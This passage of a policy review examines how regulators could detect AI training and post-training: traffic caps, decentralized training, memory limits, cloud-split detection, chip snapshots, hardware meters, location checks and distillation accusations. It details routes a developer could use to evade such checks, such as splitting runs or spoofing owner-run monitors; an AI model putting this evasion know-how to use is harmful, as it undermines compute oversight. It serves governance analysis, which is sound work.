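*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the network traffic of training and inference for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Its 671 billion gradients take up 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits each. In pretraining, every group of machines that holds a copy of the model must send and receive that much at each step. If a step takes ten seconds, traffic totals about 270 gigabytes a second. A rack of 72 chips that serves the same model to customers exchanges only text with the outside. Even at 10,000 tokens a second per chip and two bytes per token, it needs 1.4 megabytes a second, about 190,000 times less.

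Reinforcement learning falls in between when the generators and trainers are on separate chips. If DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero that way, the generators would have sent 8,192 answers to the trainers in each 18-minute cycle. At 4,000 tokens each, these come to 66 megabytes. The trainers would have sent back 1.34 terabytes of new weights for each copy of the model.

Developers can shrink the weight transfer by sending only the changes, as Cursor did. Most of the changes disappear when the weights are rounded to the 16-bit format that generating chips usually use. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that in models with up to 7 billion weights, about 99 per cent of the rounded weights stay the same from one update to the next. Sending only the changed ones cut a transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140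 megabytes, and the generators ended up with exactly the same weights as they would have after a full transfer. The same saving would cut R1-Zero's transfer to about 13 gigabytes a cycle, or somewhat more, because each cycle contained 16 updates rather than one.

| Activity, for a model with 671 billion weights | Data sent between groups of machines | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.34 TB each way every 10 seconds | 270 GB/s |
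| Reinforcement learning, all weights | 1.34 TB every 18 minutes | 1.2 GB/s |
| Reinforcement learning, changed weights only | about 13 GB every 18 minutes | 12 MB/s |
| Reinforcement learning, answers | 66 MB every 18 minutes | 0.06 MB/s |
| Serving customers from 72 chips | prompts and answers | up to 1.4 MB/s |
| Fine-tuning inside one group | nothing | 0 |

Counting the bytes sent over the network would be enough to identify large pretraining immediately. The best clue to reinforcement learning is the repeated delivery of new weights, since an ordinary inference server loads a model once and keeps it. Fine-tuning on one server sends no traffic that a monitor outside the server could count.

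### Capping the traffic

A regulator could make the links between chips too slow for training instead of monitoring them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two versions of this approach. In one, the chips form fixed groups, called pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. In the other, the regulator sets an adjustable cap on the number of chips an owner can connect, or on the bandwidth between them.

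Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype from two machines with two A100s each. When they fine-tuned models across both machines, the traffic between them averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. Serving text took about 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images took up to 700 kilobytes a second. They propose a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second, which would allow inference but make large training runs impractically slow.

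The limit also slows model loading, an innocent activity. Llama 2 70B is 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so transferring it would take 39 hours. Inspectors would have to allow an exception for loading, or check the weights first on a server they trust. The prototype also measures traffic with software on the owner's own machines, a method Sarbakysh and Moskvin call trivial to spoof.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a limit 125 times looser, 1 gigabit a second for each 72-chip rack, so that racks can also handle image-heavy requests. The company estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's biggest would then take at least 350 times as many chips or as much time. Nobody has tested the design, and an AI model generated the analysis behind the estimate. Lucid Computing also concedes that the protection is weaker for models smaller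 than the current frontier, which small post-training runs usually start from.

### Post-training inside a cap

A cap on the links between groups does not affect a run that fits inside one group. The s1 fine-tuning run used two servers, but full fine-tuning of its 32-billion-weight model needs about 512 gigabytes of memory, and a single eight-chip server has 640. One server could have finished the job in about 52 minutes without using a capped link.

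The size of the group matters as much as the speed of the link. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the 72-chip rack in Lucid Computing's design at a peak speed equal to about 164 H100s. Its 13.5 terabytes of memory are enough for full fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3. At 35 per cent utilisation, one rack would reach MIRI's limit on post-training in 20 days, and the bandwidth cap would not slow it.

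Reinforcement learning across several groups has to use the capped links. At 1 megabyte a second, 13 gigabytes of changed weights would take more than three and a half hours to arrive, much longer than R1-Zero's 18-minute cycle. At 1 gigabit a second, they would take under two minutes. Lucid Computing's other rules would probably hinder this training more than its cap would. Under those rules, racks could accept only inference requests, and a router would assign each request to a rack at random.

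Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, and they warn that a cap may not work against either.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

Caps work only as long as large training runs need fast links, as they clearly do with the standard method. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over typical home connections, at 60 megabits a second, would take 5,000 years.

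DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023, reduces traffic by making exchanges between sites rare. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. This cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the compute. Going from one site to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating from that, Epoch AI suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as one large cluster.

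Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo on their prototype. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, far above their threshold, and the monitor detected the burst. They tested only a basic version and expect that better methods could stay below the threshold.

Those methods are improving for reasons unrelated to avoiding regulation. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a way for groups of chips to keep training when another group fails or falls behind. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, 16 groups spent 86 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 per cent for a single synchronised run. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces DiLoCo's exact averaging with an approximate version, so the sites spend less time waiting,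 and reports results that are comparable to DiLoCo's or closely match them.

Developers have also completed real runs over the internet:

- **INTELLECT-1**, by the company Prime Intellect, has 10 billion weights and took 6 × 10^22 operations to pretrain. The sites trained for about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging data, so the chips were computing for roughly 84 per cent of the time.
- **Covenant-72B**, from 2026, has 72.7 billion weights and took 4.8 × 10^23 operations. According to Rahman, its chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing, and the model matched Llama 2 70B with substantially fewer training tokens. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that anyone could join or leave the run while it was under way.
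- **INTELLECT-2** applied reinforcement learning to an existing model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines generated answers, using four times as much computing as the machines that trained on them. Sending out the full weights, 62 gigabytes, took 14 minutes a round on average.

Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the operations used for Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the largest runs of this kind have grown twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models overall. It does not expect them to catch up this decade, because their organisers will struggle to gather enough chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if such training keeps scaling.

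For post-training, distributed runs should be compared with post-training compute limits rather than with frontier pretraining runs. INTELLECT-1 used 60 per cent as many operations as MIRI's post-training limit, and Covenant-72B used nearly five times as many as the limit. Both were trained over the internet. Rahman considers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to spread over many sites than pretraining, and Miahi and Belilovsky report what they believe is the first successful use of a DiLoCo-style method for reinforcement learning on language models. None of these runs had to stay secret, so they are not evidence that an operator could hide one.

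### MIRI's memory limit

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, April 2026) examined whether MIRI's own draft treaty could stop training spread over many small sites. The draft already treated machines as one cluster if they were in the same place, had links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or worked together over a network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits because links in AI data centres are faster and almost all home connections are slower. A developer with many 16-chip sites on ordinary broadband would still have been breaking the rules, but each site would have looked legal, and if inspectors had found one, its owner could have denied any connection to the others.

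The rule also counted only computing speed, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site using them could have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s and remain unregistered. More memory lets each site train a larger model, which makes a spread-out run more efficient.

Rahman, who wrote the analysis, simulated what such a run would cost a developer willing to train for two years. Under the old rule, hardware for 10^24 operations, the level at which MIRI would ban all training, would cost $1.6 million. Hardware for 10^25 operations would cost $31 million, and for 10^26, $3.8 billion. The simulation extrapolates far beyond its underlying experiments, which used models with up to 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies.

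MIRI responded by adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. According to the April post, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, published in May, gives the same figure for sites but a smaller increase in cost, roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 operations.

Extra sites raise the risk of exposure because each one needs equipment, a building and technicians, who might report it. MIRI's post says a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, but the simulation needs far fewer. A run of 10^25 operations needs 34 sites under the old rule, so about 170 with the memory limit, and even the run of 10^26 operations needs fewer than 5,000. The risk of an informer is real at 170 sites, but it is a much weaker safeguard than the post implies.

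In Rahman's simulation, slowing each site's internet connection from 100 to 10 megabits a second raises the cost of 10^25 operations from $31 million to $2.8 billion. A regulator could impose such a limit inside a monitored data centre, but limiting hidden sites would mean slowing everyone's broadband, which Rahman rejects. Rahman also expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because most of it is encrypted and a site would use less bandwidth than an ordinary American household's connection allows. Rahman prefers chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

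The memory limit has only a small effect on post-training that needs a single site. It lowers the size of the largest model that an unregistered cluster can fully fine-tune from about 250 billion weights to 80 billion. That puts the biggest openly published models further out of reach, but s1, LIMO and the largest of the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 all fit within 80 billion. Their developers could have trained them at one legal site, which would have left no second site to find or traffic between sites to measure.

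### Splitting a run among cloud providers

A developer without its own chips could instead rent them from several cloud hosts and keep each job below the reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that hosts could detect it. They assume that fewer than ten hosts can support frontier training, that these hosts verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Detection then takes three steps:

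1. Each host compares a job's total operations, its speed and the traffic between its machines with three thresholds. It labels a job that exceeds all three as training and a job that exceeds one or two as potentially training.
2. For each customer, the hosts or the central body add up the flagged jobs that ran one after another. They also add up the jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
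3. If the total operations or the combined speed is too high, an inspector investigates.

Seferis and Fist reason that a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot reduce the operations, speed and traffic that the training needs. They concede that the method would fail if sites could train together with almost no communication. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out that it also fails if a host cannot recognise training on its own chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes detection as difficult unless the hosts share information.

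The method is designed for frontier pretraining, and its thresholds become almost useless when scaled down to post-training. Seferis and Fist suggest that hosts flag jobs at a hundredth of the legal limit, so that they can add the pieces of a run together. MIRI's post-training limit is 10^23 operations, so hosts would flag jobs of 10^21 operations, which a single H100 at peak speed could perform in 12 days. Seferis and Fist also want the speed threshold low enough that a forbidden run kept below it would take at least three years. For 10^23 operations, that threshold would be about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100, so hosts would flag almost every customer who rents a server for AI work.

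Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, so inspectors would have few customers to check. Many more companies can afford a $40 fine-tuning run, and they can rent the chips from small hosts outside the group of ten.

Seferis and Fist treat a training job that exchanges data with the outside world as suspicious, because an ordinary pretraining run has no reason to do so. But a legal reinforcement learning run may do this routinely. Cursor's trainers, for example, sent out new weights after every update, so hosts would have to investigate many honest developers. The method would still be useful for a large reinforcement learning run whose generators and trainers used different hosts, since adding up the connected jobs would show its full size.

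Seferis and Fist say their approach does not cover one kind of post-training, the removal of safeguards from openly published models. Removing them takes so little computing that a developer does not need to split the run.

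## Checking declared workloads, and chips that record or limit their own use

Sensors and traffic monitors can show that a chip is probably training, but not which model it is changing or what text that model is learning from. The operator knows both, and in a declaration scheme must state what each chip did and keep records to support the statement. An inspector then checks a sample of the records, looking for false statements and for chip time that nobody has accounted for, instead of having to recognise a forbidden run among thousands of ordinary ones.

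### Snapshots and re-run training steps

Later proposals of this kind build on the scheme that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out. (Chinchilla is a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train.) The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. It also computes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one weight changes, and stores the hash where the owner cannot alter it.
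2. For every model, the developer keeps a training transcript. It contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, the random seed, and copies of the weights saved along the way (checkpoints).
3. The inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
4. The developer produces the transcript that explains each hash. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between them, and checks that the result comes close to the second checkpoint. An exact match is unlikely because of small rounding differences in the hardware.

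The repeated steps run on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have secured and isolated so that the developer's data and weights do not leak.

A snapshot is useful evidence because the data, settings and seed almost completely determine a model's weights. A developer hiding a forbidden run would have to invent a different training history that ends at the same weights, and nobody knows how hard that is. Researchers had earlier studied a similar check, called proof of learning, for proving ownership of a model, and others then found ways to fake its records. Shavit's requirement is stricter because he assumes that a cheating developer knows the true history and may be willing to use more computing on the fake than on the original run. He suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. He also wants developers to hash their data before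 training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights the firmware will record.

Reinforcement learning does not fit that last rule, because the model writes its training data during the run. Shavit leaves this problem open. A developer could hash each batch of rollouts just before training on it, which for R1-Zero would have meant one hash every 18 minutes. Checking such a run would take a large trusted cluster, about 135 H100s for a model with as many weights as DeepSeek-V3. But the inspector would need to repeat only a small part of the run. If a tenth of R1-Zero's 650 cycles were false, 22 random checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one false cycle.

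### How many chips to inspect

For a run spread over a year, Shavit's formula for the number of inspections comes to:

checks per year = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here p is the inspector's target chance of catching the run, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot of it. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days and that the inspector wants a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within a month of its end. For an owner with 1,000 H100s, the formula gives 29 checks a year at a limit of 2.6 × 10^24 operations and about 760 at MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23.

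Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could check 10 million chips for training runs of 10^25 operations, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Detecting smaller runs takes proportionally more checks, so detecting runs of 10^23 operations would take about 23,000 inspectors.

Short runs have a more basic problem, which is that the firmware may never take a snapshot while they are under way. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, the chances are:

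| Run | Chips | Duration | Any chip in the run has a snapshot | A given chip in the run has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, fine-tuning | 16 | 26 minutes | 3% | 0.2% |
| 8-billion-weight student, 400,000 collected answers | 16 | 22 hours | 77% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, both reinforcement learning stages | 512 | 278 hours | nearly 100% | 69% |

An inspector who examined every chip in the world would probably still miss the s1 run. Checking two chips from R1's cluster would detect that run nine times out of ten. Hourly snapshots would catch nearly all runs of s1's size, but each snapshot pauses the chip, and in a synchronous run all the other chips have to wait.

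Shavit does not try to cover fine-tuning, and he would exempt some chips for education and small-scale research. But his scheme would still cover small jobs on the monitored chips. An inspector cannot tell whether a fragment of weights came from a small run or a large one, so the owner would have to keep transcripts of both. If a student model were trained on answers bought from another model, the transcript would contain those answers, which power readings cannot reveal.

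### Running inference again

Shavit thinks inference is easier to check than training, because the weights stay the same and a snapshot should match the declared model. An inspector can also pick some answers from the company's log and run each prompt and answer through the declared model on a trusted cluster. The model's probabilities and the recorded random seed determine which token it should have selected at each position, so the inspector can compare those tokens with the logged answer.

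Checking an answer needs only a single forward pass, because the text already exists. If chips reach 30 per cent utilisation in that pass and 5 per cent when generating, as in the reinforcement learning estimates, the check takes a sixth of the chip time used to generate the answer.

Some tokens will differ even when the operator is honest. Chips round slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, analyses the problem of controlling this variation, among other implementation problems. An inspector would have to allow a small rate of mismatches, and the higher the allowance, the more a model can change without failing the check.

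This check could expose rollout generation in a reinforcement learning run, which a workload classifier would correctly label "inference" without showing that it is part of training. If the operator declares that the chips generating rollouts are serving a fixed model, their answers will gradually stop matching that model's as new weights arrive. The change may be slow at first because each update alters few of the rounded weights, so an inspector should sample answers from the whole period rather than a single day.

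An operator could also leave the rollouts out of the log. Only the missing chip time would then give the run away.

### Accounting for the rest of the time

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work. An inspector verifies the entries, then checks that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

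A run of a given size takes up a smaller share of chip time at a larger site. At 35 per cent utilisation, a run at MIRI's post-training limit would use 11 per cent of a month's chip time at a site with 1,000 H100s, and 0.11 per cent at one with 100,000. The s1 run would use 0.001 per cent of a month's chip time on 1,000 chips.

No inspector could account for chip time that precisely, because they would need to know how fast the declared work could have run. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for fine-tuning and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. If an operator declares a fine-tuning job at 15 per cent and the chips could have reached 35, more than half of the declared time is unexplained. For reinforcement learning, the unexplained share could be three quarters. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an unsolved problem.

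*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a way to check work without re-running it. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, record the power draw and other readings while approved work runs, and later compare the chips' readings with those records. The records give inspectors correctly labelled examples from the same machines, which general classifiers lack. MIRI's *Summary* of the work predicts that this method will make external monitoring much more effective. The authors still think classification will be hard if a state tries to cheat.

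Matching power draw against approved recordings should suit a site that serves a few approved models with software that seldom changes, because a fine-tuning job there would not resemble any of the recordings. A research cluster starts new kinds of work every week, so most mismatches there would be innocent. Matching also does not identify the weights. A chip generating rollouts with a modified copy of an approved model should draw about the same power as one serving the original, so the inspector would need a snapshot or a re-run to tell them apart.

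### Six layers, for thousands of chips

Baker and colleagues combine these checks with others in six "layers", each of which could, if fully implemented, verify compliance alone:

- security features built into the AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
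- national intelligence work

The first three need research before anyone could rely on them, and Baker and colleagues think a cheater could probably get around them today. The last three could start sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

The paper covers the use of thousands of chips for several months and deliberately excludes smaller activity, even R1's reinforcement learning, which used 512 chips. Perhaps three people would know the purpose of a fine-tuning job on two servers, so there would be few potential whistleblowers.

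### What a chip could record, prove or block

Declaration schemes rely on records that the owner has not altered. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are meant to supply these records, and some could also stop forbidden work as it happens.

A chip can sign a record with a private key stored inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record came from that chip and has not been changed. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, memory traffic and power draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks these counters as the weakest basis for enforcement against a cheating owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Tamper-resistant counters are still only a proposal, and they would also have to protect the key, since anyone who extracted it could sign false records.

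**Remote attestation** lets a chip prove to a distant server that it is genuine and that nobody has changed its configuration. It is already a commercial product, and Intel's documentation lists it for Nvidia's H100 and B200, for one chip or several together. Combined with a protected mode called a trusted execution environment, which Nvidia also sells, it could ensure that only code approved by both sides runs on the chip. MIRI warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

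A meter would keep a reliable count of the operations a chip performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three designs. The cheapest adapts the chip's existing counters. Another scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, which would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The third puts a separate processor beside the chip. The paper cites an assessment that found no working prototypes, and an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would be another four years before enough chips had the feature.

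**Expiring licences.** The scattered blocks in the second metering design would also enforce a licence. Each authorised calculation would use up part of an allowance, and the chip would stop when the allowance ran out unless the owner obtained a new one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests such licences for high-risk cases or for owners whom governments trust less. Nobody has built these licences into an AI chip for this purpose.

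**FlexHEG** (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a proposal to put a secure processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor would see the instructions and data going in and out, so it could count operations, save snapshots of memory, compare them with the declared work, and decide which other chips the AI chip may connect to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that one version could be ready in under two years and that owners could add it to existing chips. It is unknown how much passing all traffic through a second processor would slow the chip.

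Nvidia has slowed selected work once, with firmware that limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. Mining repeats a few known calculations, whereas a limit on training would have to recognise training in all its forms. It would make the same mistakes as a classifier, and each false alarm would slow down an honest customer. MIRI proposes designing chips that cannot train models at all. Companies such as Groq already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI thinks a determined state might still be able to train models on them.

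The table applies these mechanisms to three runs: the 74-minute fine-tuning job on a 70-billion-weight model, a reinforcement learning run of R1's size or larger, and the training of a student model on answers bought from another company.

| Mechanism | Status | Small fine-tuning job | Large reinforcement learning run | Student trained on bought answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | on sale | confirms chip and configuration, not purpose | same | same |
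| Tamper-resistant operation meter | proposal | about 2% of one H100's monthly operations | gives the true total | misses the teacher's operations |
| Expiring licence | proposal | fits within an ordinary allowance | stops the run if nobody renews it | fits within an ordinary allowance |
| FlexHEG | proposal | can record the weights before and after | can record trainers and generators | can record the student, not the seller |
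| Chip that slows or blocks training | used for mining, proposed for training | blocked, with all permitted training | blocks trainers, not generators | blocked, with all permitted training |

No mechanism that counts or caps operations can stop the smallest jobs without also stopping normal business. A licence that lets an H100 serve customers for a month must permit about 40 times as many operations as the 74-minute job needs.

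### A meter that follows the model

A counter that added up operations for each model, instead of each chip, would be more useful against post-training. Shavit's snapshots and the FlexHEG designs contain the necessary parts. When a chip loads a set of weights, it would hash them and look up the hash in a register. When training changes the weights, the chip would sign a record with the old hash, the new hash and the number of operations in between. The register would add those operations to the model's running total.

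Suppose a developer post-trains a published model in 12 jobs of 9 × 10^21 operations, each continuing from the result of the last. Each job is under MIRI's declaration threshold, and 16 H100s could finish one in about 19 days. A classifier would correctly label all 12 as "training", and an inspector who checked any one of them would find a permitted run. The meter would show a total of 1.08 × 10^23 operations, which is above the limit on post-training.

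The meter would also help with reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, the compute estimate based on chips and dates is nearly 60 times the one based on tokens, and a meter would show whether the run was above or below the limit. If the chips that generated the model's outputs also had meters, their records would show a new version of the same model every 18 minutes, which would reveal that part of the run.

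The meter would be accurate but of little use for a student model trained on bought answers. The seller's chips would have recorded the computation that produced those answers as ordinary use of the teacher model. For DeepSeek's largest distilled model, the meter would correctly report a training run below the declaration threshold.

Such a meter needs a reliable way to identify the base model. Shavit's scheme would require every training run to start from random weights generated by a known method, so that a developer cannot report one long run as several short ones. That rule would forbid post-training. To permit it, the register would also have to accept listed base models as starting points and reject any other weights that did not come from a recorded run. A hash alone cannot show that a model derives from a listed one, because changing a single weight produces an unrelated hash. Anyone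 can hash a model whose weights are public, but for a closed model the register would depend on the developer for the hash.

During LoRA fine-tuning, a meter that hashed only the frozen weights would record an approved model doing nothing unusual. It would also have to hash the added weights, which means finding them in the chip's memory. Shavit describes finding the weights as a problem even in ordinary training, because different programs store them in different places.

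Metering must also cover nearly every capable chip. At 35 per cent utilisation, nine H100s without meters could perform 10^23 operations in a year. The register would block a model trained on them from running at a metered site, but nothing would stop the developer from using it elsewhere. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the security features his scheme needs. The number of unmetered chips grows each year that new ones are sold without meters.

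### Chip-security law and location checks

The chip-security measures closest to becoming law concern where chips are. The US Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad, to keep them from reaching countries such as China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, the congressional leaders whose approval the Act needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

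The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department a year from enactment to impose the requirement. Its definition of a security mechanism is broad enough to include periodic inspections of the buyer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can move chips before an inspection they expect. The bill covers only chips outside the United States, so even a stronger mechanism under it would leave out the country with the largest AI developers.

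The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the act's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

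On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to TechInformed. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia also plans physical checks. It has given no start date for the requirement and has not disclosed any penalties, according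 to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

A location check can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not whether it is serving a chatbot or post-training a model. It also does not identify the user, since a company can rent chips abroad without importing any (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, data centres outside the United States may need a licence to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing it gets, so a small fine-tuning job would probably go unnoticed.

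Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate has passed the bill, which covers smuggling but not how people use the chips.

Fleet Intelligence may still help detect training, because it does more than check locations. According to Nvidia, an agent on each customer's server streams telemetry to a cloud service, and TechRadar reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses telemetry to recognise training, but Nvidia presents its tool as a way to monitor the health, integrity and inventory of chips, and has not announced any plan to classify their workloads. Because the agent runs on the customer's own machine, its readings could be altered before they reach Nvidia. Nvidia's attestation,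 available for its two newest chip generations, confirms that a chip is genuine and its configuration untouched, but does not prove that the readings arrived unaltered.

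## Detecting distillation from the teacher model's side

Training a student model can take two servers and less than two weeks, so satellites and power meters are unlikely to detect it. But the student needs a teacher's answers, and when the teacher is a commercial model, the company that runs it handles every request. The company therefore has information that a sensor on the student's chips can't provide: the account, payment method and network address behind each request, and usually the text of the prompt.

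### Who has accused whom

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its terms of service.

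By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives volumes for five of them, from which the daily averages below follow:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Average per day, September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
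| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

Anthropic had earlier given American lawmakers a much lower figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Both counts can be right only if the campaign averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day after 5 June until the end of July, compared with a peak that Anthropic puts at nearly 3 million. The other possibility is that Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

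Anthropic linked accounts to companies by comparing IP addresses and request metadata, and other companies sometimes confirmed that they had seen the same users. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. When it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A provider normally sees a customer's requests but not what the customer does with the answers. In some of these cases Anthropic saw more, because the developers also used Claude to build their training systems. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor its training runs. This is the strongest evidence in either report, but outsiders cannot verify it because Anthropic published counts and descriptions, not the logs.

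OpenAI made its accusation in a February memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. It wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work (Taipei Times, 2026). The quoted passages include no volumes, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's figures. Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

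DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on the memo. China's government called the American claims "unfounded accusations" and said distillation was common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. In private talks in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

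### What governments have done

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), which names six companies and puts their total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges.

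Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The complaints about distillation concern false accounts, broken contracts and possible theft of intellectual property; distillation itself is not illegal. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed nobody over distillation by mid-October. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government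 to make such listings and pass a House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

### What gives a distiller away

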